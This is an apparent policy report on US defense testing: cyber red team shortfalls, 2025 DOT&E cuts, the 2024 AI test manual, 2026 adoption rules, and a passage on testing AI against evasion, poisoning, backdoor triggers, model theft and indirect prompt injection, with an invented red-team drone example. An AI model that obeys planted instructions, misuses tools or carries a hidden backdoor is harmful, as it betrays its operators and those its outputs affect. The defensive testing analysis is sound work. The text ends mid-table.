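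In fiscal 2018, DOT&E had already described a gap between its red teams and the most capable attackers, ExecutiveGov reported. In 2019 it called the gap "widening," partly because foreign attackers were improving and partly because some red teams were getting worse. A lack of expertise and money had weakened several certified teams so much that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively, and they risked losing their certification. DOT&E sent experts to help and hoped to have the teams ready again in fiscal 2020, but warned that this would require much more support from the services that owned them.

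In fiscal 2021, DOT&E compared what intelligence agencies knew about advanced attackers with what red teams could imitate. The most common gaps included too little time on the network, limited tools, weak techniques, unrealistic rules of engagement and no plan for a whole campaign. Better operators would help with some of these, but even a government's best hackers would do worse than usual if they had only two weeks and weren't allowed to break anything.

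DOT&E still saw a "large gap" in fiscal 2022, and its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* described experienced operators leaving for companies that paid well and let them work from home. By fiscal 2023, DOT&E wrote, the test teams had lost many of their mid-level and most expert people over several years, and replacing them would take many more years. The teams also often couldn't make full use of what intelligence agencies knew about advanced attackers, because it was too highly classified.

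DOT&E had an interest in saying this because it was asking for money for red teams. But it was also admitting that its own tests were weaker than they should be, and Congress and the Inspector General were worried about the red teams too.

Some networks did become harder to attack. In fiscal 2022, red teams at two or more of the military's major commands could not break in, or could not move around the network even when given access. Failure despite being given access is better evidence of strong defenses, because the team did not have to spend time getting through the outer barrier. DOT&E concluded that network defenses had improved against low- and mid-level threats. The evidence does not support a broader conclusion, because the red teams could not convincingly imitate more capable attackers.

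Testers can find serious weaknesses when they start looking in a new place, as they did with attacks by radio. Aircraft, ships and vehicles pass commands between devices over shared lines called data buses, and many use the 1553 bus instead of internet technology. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E said that testers were still developing tools to assess such systems. In 2022 and 2023, relatively simple attacks sent by radio caused major disruptions to missions. Weapons had probably had some of these weaknesses for years. A team that tested only internet connections would not have found them however long it worked, just as the team in the example could not find a flaw that required an unfamiliar technique.

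According to Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, the annual report for fiscal 2024 still described testers as lacking the facilities, tools and expertise for new technologies, including cyber. A year later, DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* called for more expertise in clouds, unusual network protocols, radio links and the use of AI in cyberattack and defense.

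### Eight certified teams

In an earlier directive, the Department of Defense told the director of the National Security Agency to set up a program to certify red teams. For fiscal 2019, DOT&E listed eight certified teams that took part in its tests and assessments. The Air Force and the Army had two each, and the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency had one each. These organizations also had their own work for the teams, so test agencies had to compete for the teams' time.

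In the same year, DOT&E monitored the 60-odd operational tests and supported 38 assessment events and six long-running operations at commands and services. Other cyber units helped the eight teams, and some events did not need a red team. Still, if several of the eight were no longer fit for the work, the others had a heavy workload. Long tests were especially hard to staff, since a team that spends six months on one network cannot run a dozen two-week tests elsewhere during that time.

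Nobody had settled how many teams the Department needed. In the 2020 *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components*, the Department's Inspector General recommended an analysis to determine the number of teams and the minimum staff for each. The federal inspectors general's website lists that recommendation as open.

In January 2024 the Department of Defense's chief information officer tried to improve how the teams were managed by issuing *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), an instruction that sets policy and assigns responsibilities for them. It was meant to fill gaps in earlier guidance, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024). Clearer roles may prevent some wasted effort, but they don't give the teams more expert operators.

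Congress ordered a joint assessment of the red teams in the defense act for fiscal 2020. Four years later, its *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 1507* gave four senior officials 90 days to review what had been done about the resulting recommendations. It gave them 180 days to produce a plan for giving the teams enough people and skill to meet current and future demand. The plan had to state the funding, staff, and access to information on advanced foreign attackers that the teams would need, and update the standards for training and equipping them.

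DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report marked the work under section 1507 as complete. That must refer to the paperwork, because the same report says the Department still needs more trained red teams and testers. Congress requires DOT&E to describe progress and remaining shortfalls in its annual reports until 2031. Those updates would show whether the plan worked, but the public may not see them, because the unclassified reports are no longer on the office's website.

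### The cuts of May 2025

The exercise assessments that Congress ordered in fiscal 2003 became DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program. The program pays for red teams to attack commands during exercises, sends in specialists, and develops tools that weapons testers can also use. GAO reported in June 2026 that the program had 10 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 5 that June after Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E, and 9 in January 2026. By then the program had regained most of the positions it lost, but DOT&E as a whole had regained only a small share.

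Those figures leave out contractors. Hegseth's order also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that kept the office's test data. DOT&E staff lost access to that data for about two months, according to Senator Warren's office, which cites GAO. They also had less workspace approved for classified material. That matters especially for cyber tests, because reports describing how to break into a weapon are secret and officials can read them only in a secure room.

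The oversight list dropped abruptly from 265 programs to 173, after ranging between 237 and 266 from fiscal 2021 to 2024. The staff cuts don't explain all of the drop. Some programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had canceled or merged others, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed its oversight. But DOT&E can't insist that tests include a realistic attacker if a program is off the list.

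Many programs were never on the list. The Department buys a growing number of weapons through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route that Congress created. According to Senator Warren's office, the list included 15 of about 110 such efforts as of February 2026. DOT&E staff told GAO they worried that the services could use this route to avoid certain operational tests.

Hegseth said that an internal review had found work in the office that was redundant, nonessential or not required by law, and that it slowed the delivery of weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, he estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. In a speech quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), he also defended taking risks in general: "We mean to increase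 acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

He has a point about delay, because troops who wait three more years for a new radio have to keep using the old one, which may be easier to hack. The services' own agencies still run the tests, and their work probably overlaps somewhat with a central office's. If the office spent its time on duplicate reviews, cutting those would do little harm.

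But the argument is weaker for cyber testing. A flaw that isn't discovered goes into the field with the weapon and becomes an operational risk. The test attack usually takes a few weeks in a program that lasts years, so skipping it saves little time. Repairs can take much longer. Program managers may decide that some repairs aren't worth the delay, but they need the test results to decide. Senator Warren's office says that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had not provided any analysis to justify the cuts.

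Congress has pushed back somewhat. The fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, including money for research centers that support it. DOT&E has also said it plans to study what expertise the test workforce lacks.

It is too early to say how much the cuts have affected cyber tests. All the limits described so far existed before May 2025, and the count of civilian positions does not show how many red team operators were available. The loss of expertise may take several years to appear in test results, and even then the results could be mistaken for a sign of better security.

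### Findings that nobody fixed

Officials from the program that had corrected only 1 of 20 known vulnerabilities told GAO that they had identified a solution, but that for some reason nobody had put it in place. They blamed an error by the contractor. In another test, the team got in through 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

Leaving some flaws unfixed can be reasonable. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E wrote that new vulnerabilities were appearing faster than the Department could patch them, and that attackers could weaponize most of them within 30 days. It advised the Department to concentrate on the flaws that threatened critical missions. But the next team took control of this system through flaws the program had left, so the program had not simply fixed one serious flaw and left 19 trivial ones.

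In 2012 the Inspector General reported that red teams did not effectively report their results to the organizations they tested, and that those organizations did not effectively correct the flaws. When auditors followed up in 2020, they found that organizations still did not fix vulnerabilities consistently, including some from the first audit, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon study finds military experts fail to report* (2020). Defense One (2020) reported that no organization was responsible for ensuring that anyone acted on red team findings. Once the team left, the people who received its report could delay repairs without explaining why to anyone.

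DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* recommended basic steps that US Southern Command had not taken. The command should rank its unfixed vulnerabilities by risk and deal with the worst immediately. If it could not fix one at once, it should write a plan with dates for its commander to approve. The Department agreed with all the recommendations. The Joint Staff also agreed to change its rules to require organizations to address red team findings and report what they had done, according to Nextgov's *DOD's Inconsistent Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities Is a Waste, Pentagon's Watchdog Says* (2020). Four recommendations are still listed as open.

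The full audit is classified. The public excerpts give no count of unfixed flaws and mostly concern commands and their networks. The Inspector General had started another audit to check whether programs fixed the flaws that testers found while the Department was buying a system, which would have revealed more about weapons. The January 2020 memorandum on that audit, DoD OIG's *Audit of Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020), is filed as a termination, so the office seems to have ended it early.

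DOT&E has a better record of checking repairs in its own assessment program. Its teams explain to a command exactly how they got in, help it develop fixes, and return to see whether the same attack still works. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E wrote that commands "almost always" did better in the next assessment. It gave no figures, and a command may prepare for the attacks it remembers. But if the old attack fails, that is good evidence that the command fixed that flaw. Weapon programs could use the same method, though their repairs often depend on a manufacturer.

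### Longer attacks, specialists and faster tools

The most direct remedy for short tests is to let red teams stay longer. DOT&E calls this persistent cyber operations. A red team works on a live military network for months, so it can explore quietly, gain more access and choose when to attack. It can then pass its access to the team playing the enemy in a large exercise, so that team doesn't spend a two-week exercise trying to get in.

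DOT&E paid for such operations at six commands and services in fiscal 2019. It reported that the teams found critical vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had missed, and that the commands made repairs. This fits the calculation, in which a team is far more likely to find a given flaw in six months of searching than in ten days. DOT&E did not publish how many flaws the teams found or how long each one took to find, so the actual rate of discovery is unknown.

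The operations were often less persistent than their name suggested. In fiscal 2021, DOT&E admitted that a shortage of planners and operators had made them more "part-time." In fiscal 2023, DOT&E supported seven commands and used three certified red teams. In one operation, all three teams spent about six months working on networks in several parts of the world, using real intelligence to choose targets. They had to divide that time among many networks, so each network received much less than six months of the three teams' attention.

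These operations also mostly attack networks rather than weapons. A red team can spend months on a headquarters' computers while people keep working, but nobody will let it interfere with a fighter's controls in flight. In fiscal 2022, a long operation covered the networks that the Missile Defense Agency uses to develop its weapons, but not the networks that would operate them in a war. That operation could still find ways for an enemy to steal designs or tamper with software before delivery.

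When testers can't attack the real system, they can sometimes attack a copy. The Cyber Assessment Program has been paying for a detailed virtual copy of some of the older computers that control nuclear forces. The real computers have too little spare capacity for operations and testing at the same time. A team could try attacks on the copy that would be far too dangerous on the originals, but the results would be useful only if the copy had the same flaws. DOT&E planned to validate the copy before relying on it.

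To make the red teams more skilled, DOT&E brings in specialists from national laboratories, universities, industry and government. They have helped test the F-35 and F-22 fighters and the new land-based nuclear missile. Borrowing experts for a difficult test is quicker than training a whole red team, but by fiscal 2023 demand was still growing, and DOT&E named hiring and retention as the red teams' main problem.

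Automation could reduce the work for the people who remain. DOT&E began developing partly automated methods in fiscal 2019. By 2023 it was supporting tools that record and display what a red team does. It was also supporting a tool that disguises the team's software from virus scanners, which lets a team with modest resources look more like an advanced attacker. That year DOT&E also started a project to find tools that would automate more of the red teams' routine tasks.

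Some evidence suggests that automated analysis can help. In fiscal 2021, a DOT&E team used machine learning to examine very large sets of Defense Department network traffic data and found previously undetected problems. But this was a search through records rather than an attack, and DOT&E has not published a comparison of red teams with and without automated attack tools.

In the invented example, a tool that doubled the team's rate would raise its chance of finding the flaw in ten days from 39 to 63 percent, the same gain as doubling the length of the test. That would be a large improvement for a team that can't get more time. But the tool wouldn't help the team test a contractor's network that it has no permission to attack, and an enemy can use faster tools too.

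## 2020 to 2026: AI written into the same test rules

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence. The Department's AI systems were to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two bear directly on testing. The Department defines a reliable system as one that has explicit uses and is tested for safety, security and effectiveness in those uses for as long as it stays in service. A governable system is one that people can shut down if it behaves in unintended ways.

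The principles included no procedure for test agencies to follow, and the existing test procedure did not obviously suit AI. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a panel set up by Congress, said traditional testing was an inefficient way to show that AI would behave as intended around people and other systems. It wanted "an entirely new type of T&E" (test and evaluation), according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023).

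The Department of Defense mostly kept its existing type of test for AI. On December 9, 2024, it issued rules for operational tests of AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), along with the survivability manual that now covers cyberattack. The same test agencies write the plans, DOT&E approves them for the same list of programs, and evaluators still judge whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable.

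The manual applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems whichever route the Department uses to buy them. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labeled examples, as they would for the vehicle-spotting software described earlier. The Department left out reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), generative AI (models that produce text or images) and other advanced types until testers have mature procedures for them. A generative model inside a weapon must still undergo any operational and cyber tests the general rules require, but its testers have no procedure written for AI. By 2026 the Department was in more of a hurry to adopt generative models than any other type of AI.

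### The manual, clause by clause

The manual uses "must" and "will" for instructions and "may" and "should" for options and advice. For example, suppose the Army wants to put the vehicle-spotting software on a small drone.

The program's master plan must include a model card and a data card. A model card is a short document on what a model can do, where it fails and how it scored in tests. A data card describes where a dataset came from and how people processed it. Testers might learn from the data card, before flying any drones, that the training pictures contained no snow. But another paragraph of the rules requires the program manager to develop such cards only "as necessary," so a reluctant manager could find some support for leaving them out.

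The master plan must also include measures such as precision and recall. Suppose there are 120 vehicles in the test area and the software marks 100 objects, 90 of which are vehicles. Its precision is 90 out of 100, or 90 percent, and its recall is 90 out of 120, or 75 percent. DoD sets no minimum for either, so someone in each program has to choose one. That is reasonable in a general manual, because a missed vehicle matters more before an ambush than in a traffic count.

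The rules on data are the most detailed. Developers train the model on one dataset and tune it on a second. They share a third with the testers, so that both can check the finished model in the same way. The testers withhold a fourth, the independent test set, because developers who had it could adjust the model until it did well on those pictures, and the score would then show little about how it does on new ones. This set shares no pictures with the other three, and it has to represent real operations and include conditions missing from the training data, such as snow.

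The other three datasets "should" be realistic but are not required to be. The wording on secrecy is also inconsistent. Test agencies must hold back data for the independent test, but under another clause the data need only be "not used for training," a condition the shared set would meet. The program manager and the test organizations appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data. The trusted agent in a cyber test has a different job.

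Test plans must account for anything in the environment that could push the system past its expected limits. Testers must gather evidence across the full range of conditions in which troops will use the system. They may test the model by itself, but they must also test it inside the complete system and consider whether shrinking it to fit the drone's small computer made it perform worse. DoD's examples of what could go wrong include hallucinations, even though these are mainly a fault of the generative models it excluded.

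Test agencies also have to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside its normal limits, and whether they recognize unexpected behavior in time to prevent harm. Cyber testers had already seen crews mistake an attack for an ordinary computer crash. A drone operator may similarly trust software that wasn't trained on snowy scenes and not look for the vehicles it missed. DoD leaves the number of users to observe and the acceptable failure rate to each test plan.

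Survivability tests must include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction attacks. An attacker poisons a model by tampering with its data, and evades it by deceiving it in use, for example with misleading paint on a truck. The tests must also follow the survivability manual, which requires cooperative and adversarial stages. But the AI manual does little more than name the attacks. Its glossary defines extraction as retrieving information from data "using AI techniques," which fits an ordinary use of AI better than an attack on an AI system.

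The retesting clauses go further than anything DOT&E wrote for cyber in 2014. The program manager must set criteria for when a fielded system needs another operational test. Test plans must record how often developers retrain the models and whether they do so during the test. Testers must help detect data drift, a gradual change in the data the system receives, and support a return to an earlier version if the new one causes problems. But because each program manager sets the criteria, one who wants to avoid testing could choose criteria that would rarely trigger a retest.

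### Guidebooks and owners

For tests during development, the Department has so far relied on advice. In February 2025, the developmental test office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering released the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025). The Department added a guidebook for autonomous systems in September (Department of Defense, 2025). In slides from mid-2025, CSIAC (2025), a Department information center for cybersecurity and software, explained that instructions and manuals set requirements, and guidebooks explain how to meet them. CSIAC still listed the instruction on developmental testing as a future document.

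Cyber testing began the same way, and about ten and a half years passed between its first developmental guidebook and the binding manual that Jamison reported on. At that pace, AI would get its own developmental test manual in late 2035. The cyber manual covers some attacks on AI, but it was not written to test whether a model works in conditions such as snow.

The AI manual makes a third body, the Chief Digital and AI Office, responsible for policy on defining testable AI requirements, guidance on test methods, and coordinating shared tools with the other two offices. Its 2024 test framework falls under the second duty, so it is also guidance.

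In August 2025 the Department moved the AI office from the Deputy Secretary to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. The Under Secretary therefore now oversees both the AI office and the developmental test office, which could help them agree on a single set of advice. But the AI office also leads the adoption of AI across the Department, and its Responsible AI Division has to assess systems rigorously while removing rules that slow them down. Congress made DOT&E independent to avoid this kind of conflict.

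The division is also short of people. By February 2026, the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts, according to GAO findings reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO recommended that the AI chief define roles and meeting frequency for the forum where the Department's organizations are supposed to settle problems with responsible AI.

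No one is clearly responsible for deciding how good a model has to be. The AI office sets policy on defining requirements, each program's test working group helps choose the measures, and DOT&E reviews the result only for programs on its oversight list. That list had 173 programs of every kind in September 2025, while GAO reports 378 uses of AI across the Department as of February 2026. The two counts are not directly comparable, since one program can contain several uses of AI, but many of the 378 are probably outside the list.

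The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2026 defense bill would have the AI chief set up a cross-functional team, and would also require teams to test and experiment with AI (Maher, 2025, *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI*).

### Compared with cyber in 2014

When DOT&E first required cyber tests for an operational test to count as adequate, it already had several things that made the requirement workable, and AI testers have some of them.

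| What testers need | Cyber, August 2014 | AI, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement to test against | The system's existing mission measures | The same, plus model measures with thresholds that each program chooses |
| A defined procedure | An open examination, then an attack during a mission | A list of subjects to evaluate, with two stages only for survivability |
| Mandatory data | Technique, starting point, time, difficulty and result of each attack; detection and recovery times | Model and data cards, and held-back test data; most other measurements depend on the plan |
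| Trained teams | Red teams certified by the National Security Agency | AI experts in each program's test working group, with no certification |
| An office that can call a test inadequate | DOT&E, which tied adequacy to its procedures | DOT&E, using criteria that test agencies define |

The first row should cause the least trouble. Testers answered the complaint about missing cyber requirements by measuring how well units carried out their missions, and they can do the same for AI. If a unit with the drone has to report an enemy column within ten minutes, testers can measure how often it does so in snow, regardless of any recall requirement in the contract.

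The lack of a defined procedure is more serious. In 2014 DOT&E could check whether a plan contained both stages, but a test agency can mention every subject in the AI manual and still test very little. Suppose two agencies promise to include snow. One uses 50 snowy pictures of vehicles and the other uses 5,000, and in both tests the software finds 60 percent of the vehicles. Both tests cover snow, but the second measures the software's performance much more precisely. If the pictures are independent of one another, the 80 percent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 69 percent in the first test and from about 59 to 61 percent in the second.

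DoD did tell test agencies to define what makes an AI test adequate. Its manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match real operations. These are sensible examples, but the manual sets no threshold for either. DOT&E can still reject a plan with 50 pictures, but it would have to argue the point program by program, whereas in 2014 it could cite its own procedure.

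DOT&E still rejects some plans. In fiscal 2025, it approved 28 master plans or test strategies and 87 plans for individual tests, and rejected one of each. It rejected both because the programs lacked the resources to validate their simulations. AI programs could often face the same problem, because the AI manual relies on simulation for conditions too rare or dangerous to stage. Programs on DOT&E's list also need its approval to depart from the manual.

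Program managers must give AI testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, an advantage that cyber testers lacked in 2014. But a manufacturer may regard both as trade secrets and will probably hand them over only if the contract requires it. The manual tells test organizations to work on contracts with the program manager, who makes the decision. Cyber requirements often failed to reach contractors at this step.

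Congress has shown some interest in testing AI against attacks. The Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a report called *Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability*. DOT&E lists it as complete, but the entry doesn't include the committee's questions or the answers. The answers would be useful because the AI manual contains little about attacks. The request probably came in Senate Report 118-188, which accompanied the committee's fiscal 2025 defense bill and also contained the order for GAO's review of responsible AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* dates the Senate report to July 8, 2024.

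### Thirty days to adopt a new model

In January 2026 the Secretary issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. As GAO describes it, the strategy calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing and sets new timelines for development. It directs the Department to use models whose makers do not restrict lawful military uses. It also calls for measuring how new AI tools affect missions, which is close to what operational testers already do.

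*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) identifies two other provisions that affect testing more directly. A Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements on testing, contracting and hiring. The Department must also adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of their release.

The board cannot waive laws such as *Title 10*, so it cannot excuse a major weapons program from its operational test or from DOT&E's approval of the plan. The AI manual is a Department rule, so the board could presumably waive its requirements for model cards, held-back data and retesting criteria. But the manual lets DOT&E decide whether programs on its list may depart from those requirements, and it is unclear whether the board or DOT&E would prevail in a disagreement. Most commercial chat models are unlikely to count as major weapons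 programs, so the law would protect few of their tests from a waiver.

The 30-day deadline also fits badly with the existing timetable. For programs on the oversight list, test agencies must send DOT&E their final survivability test plans at least 30 days before a test. Even if an agency wrote its plan on the day a model came out, the test could not begin until about the deadline for the Department to adopt the model. DOT&E could avoid this by approving one plan for a series of releases, much as programs can already reuse a plan for regression tests.

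The number of models has also grown. On May 1, 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on the use of its Claude model, the Department went from one to eight frontier AI vendors on its most highly classified networks. If each vendor released four important models a year, testers would have 32 to evaluate, or about one every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Department has not expanded its evaluation facilities or staff to match.

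On June 5 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The new memorandum has four pillars (adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability) and sets deadlines for several agencies to change how they buy, deploy and secure AI. It requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and deploy new models within about a month.

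Assurance means making sure that AI is reliable and controllable and that it follows the law. Kane and Chaudhry object that the President assigned no office or money to it, which is a serious gap given how many offices already share the work. There is some reason to expect more. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says the four pillars will probably become contract requirements. A vendor that has to prove reliability to get paid may do so even without a dedicated assurance office, though someone in the government would still have to check the proof.

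The law firm also expects the Pentagon to revise its main policy on autonomous weapons soon. The AI manual takes part of its authority from that policy, and test plans must comply with the policy where it applies, so a revision could change what testers must do even if the manual stays the same.

### The case for faster tests

People who want faster testing have good arguments. A model can change several times while testers write up their results, and even a careful report on last year's version doesn't help people using this year's. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the Pentagon's first AI chief doubted that every update should go back to a central test facility. "Not in the heat of war," he said. He suggested training people in combat units to test AI themselves, perhaps with a uniform patch to show they had qualified. Another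 person quoted there worried about "getting bogged down in process" and said some surprises are unavoidable because nobody can test AI in every combination of circumstances.

Some safety rules may also be stricter than necessary. The think tank CNAS (2025) noted that a failed test of an uncrewed vehicle does not endanger people the way a failed test of a crewed one does, and recommended that test safety policies reflect this. Testers could then let a drone crash in conditions they would never allow for a piloted aircraft, which would save time and probably teach them more.

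In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry accept much of this. They think many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were long overdue for removal, and they call the old approach of testing once and deploying forever obsolete for generative models. But they object that the Pentagon removed the old checks before it had built new ones. Despite its faster rules, the Pentagon also missed its own July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, and by August it had not said where they stood.

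In the campaign against Iran, Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Claude is a generative model, the kind that the AI manual excludes. Advocates of speed can cite the campaign as evidence that commanders need these tools now. But someone reviewing 1,000 targets in a day, working around the clock, has under a minute and a half for each. If that person tends to trust a fluent recommendation with exact coordinates, errors will get through unless someone has already found where the model makes them.

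Some of their evidence is weaker. They cite HalluLens, an April 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. It does not cover the models the Department adopted in 2026, and answering factual questions is a poor substitute for a targeting task. The wide range does support their point that reliability depends heavily on the job, so the Department can find out how well a model does a military job only by testing it on that job.

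They also argue that rushing evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a tool whose failures nobody has mapped, and then stop using it. This is plausible, and it gives advocates of speed their own reason to want tests. Testing under *Title 10* may be slow, but much of the delay people complain about comes from waiting for a single large test at the end. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* proposes letting sound evidence from developmental tests count toward operational findings, while keeping tests rigorous and independent. That seems a better way to save time than waiving the tests.

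### The director and the manual in late 2026

Amy Henninger, DOT&E's new Director, promised at her hearing in July 2025 to press for speed and "automation everywhere," though not at the expense of live tests, according to Defense One's *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants* (2025). She had earlier advised the office's Director on software and cybersecurity and worked as a scientist at an AI start-up. The Senate confirmed her that December in a 53 to 43 vote on a long list of nominees, according to Breaking Defense's *Senate confirms Coast Guard’s new top admiral, other key DoD officials* (2025). She took office on March 23, 2026, according to DOT&E's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*.

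In her written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, Henninger said she wanted to shift an office built around hardware toward software and data, and to collect evidence in many small tests over a system's life. She considered slow delivery itself a risk, because adversaries often update their systems faster. She also listed generative AI among the technologies that operational testing had to account for, and promised that program officials would not influence her decisions.

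The December 2024 text of the AI manual still appears to be current, but it may change. In its annual report of March 2026, DOT&E announced that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. It also wanted to reduce, and if possible end, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. A revision could add the missing procedures for generative models or drop requirements that slow programs down.

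Combining the tests would save time, but it could spoil the independent data. If the contractor's engineers and the operational testers work from the same pictures, the engineers will already have seen the pictures used to test their system. The two groups could share almost everything else, including the drones, the range and the troops, as long as someone outside the program withholds one set of pictures from the engineers.

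Henninger also promised the senators regular and detailed reporting on test findings. The public can no longer read the office's annual reports on its website, and the oversight lists have become much harder to find, according to POGO. Without a current list, outsiders cannot easily tell which of the Department's AI systems DOT&E is overseeing.

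## Applying the two-stage cyber test to attacks on AI

The AI manual of December 2024 tells survivability testers to attack a system's model and data but hardly explains how. Cyber testers have had a two-stage procedure since 2014, an open examination followed by an attack during a mission. Resistance to attacks on AI, like resistance to cyberattacks, depends on who is attacking, so testers could add these attacks to the two stages they already run. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on Air Force testing, similarly recommends that testers keep all the traditional cyber tests and add attacks on the AI component.

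### Four kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives the current taxonomy of attacks on AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It classifies them by the type of AI, the stage of the AI's life at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Four kinds of attack cover most of what a weapons tester would have to consider.

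In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. Researchers have made image software mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and misidentify people wearing glasses.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself. The model may get worse at everything, or only at the cases the attacker cares about. With a backdoor, the model works normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

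Theft can mean copying the model or recovering information about its training data. Stolen training pictures could show an enemy which of its vehicles American analysts have photographed, and a stolen model lets the enemy practice evading it in private. The Department's AI manual lists "interrogation", or querying a model, as a separate attack, but it is mostly a means of theft.

Language models are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document, email or web page and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The model may then produce false answers, leak data or misuse its tools. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Army wants agents that take in data from its network sensors and act against intruders automatically. An intruder can influence some of the data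 such agents read. An Army official quoted in the article worried that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

Vassilev and colleagues leave out mistakes that a model makes without an attacker, such as missing vehicles in snow.

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

The vehicle-spotting software in the earlier invented example finds 95 in 100 vehicles when the pictures resemble its training pictures. That is an average. Write f for the classifier, x for a picture and y for its correct label. Average accuracy is the probability that the classifier is right about a random picture from those the unit meets in use:

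average accuracy = P[f(x) = y]

An enemy can change the picture, for instance by painting the vehicle. Let S(x) be the set of all versions of x that the enemy could produce, including the original. Worst-case accuracy counts a picture as a success only if the classifier gets every version right:

worst-case accuracy = P[f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)]

Because S(x) includes the original picture, worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than average accuracy. If the enemy gains a new ability, S(x) grows, and worst-case accuracy falls or stays the same. A classifier therefore has a separate worst-case accuracy for each set of abilities that testers assume. Suppose the testers have 1,000 pictures of vehicles and somehow know how the classifier would respond to every version.

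| What the enemy can change | Vehicles recognized in every version | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 950 | 95% |
| Where and how the driver parks | 900 | 90% |
| Also paint, netting and markings | 300 | 30% |
| Also the digital picture on its way to the classifier | 20 | 2% |

An enemy who can rewrite the drone's pictures could simply erase the vehicles, and a human analyst would miss them too, so the last row is less alarming than it looks. Testers need intelligence about the enemy to know which row matters.

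In practice, nobody can try every version. The classifier might recognize a vehicle in 200 versions and miss it in the next, so a test gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. More searching can lower that figure but never raise it. A short cyber test that finds no flaws is limited in the same way, because a longer test might find some.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no change within a given limit will fool a classifier, for example no change confined to one patch of the image. The National Academies call this certifiable robustness. They write that it has worked only in restrictive cases and has usually reduced accuracy and increased computing time, though less so with newer methods.

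A real enemy may also fail to find the most damaging change, so accuracy in the field usually falls between the worst case and the average. To test for poisoning, testers would have to consider every model that the corrupted data could produce. Theft doesn't change a model's accuracy, so testers have to record what the attacker learned instead.

### Forty launchers and a drone

This example is invented too. A battalion's drone watches roads for rocket launchers, which travel alone. The classifier draws boxes around vehicles in the video, and an operator checks each box and reports the launchers. The program has accepted a requirement that the unit report at least 80 percent of the launchers within ten minutes.

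In the cooperative stage, testers get the model, its training pictures, and the model and data cards. The data card shows that a fifth of the pictures came from a website where anyone can upload. The drone's copy of the model is not encrypted, so an enemy who shot down a drone could study the model. The testers also find that markings on a launcher's roof can hide it from the classifier. In computer tests, the classifier recognizes only 35 percent of marked launchers, but in flight it recognizes about half, because glare and the angle of view spoil some of the markings.

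The program encrypts the model within a week. Replacing the public pictures and retraining the model will take two months. The engineers could also train it to recognize marked launchers, but in a trial this lowers its accuracy on ordinary vehicles from 95 to 91 percent. The program decides against that training and suggests that operators also scan the video outside the boxes.

In the adversarial stage, the red team plays an enemy that intelligence analysts consider likely. This enemy has no access to the drone's network and has never seen its model, but it has bought a similar model. The National Academies point out that an attack developed on an accessible model may also work on another. Forty launchers cross the area, and the team marks 20 of them. Two units take turns, and the classifier performs equally well for both.

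| | 20 plain launchers | 20 marked launchers |
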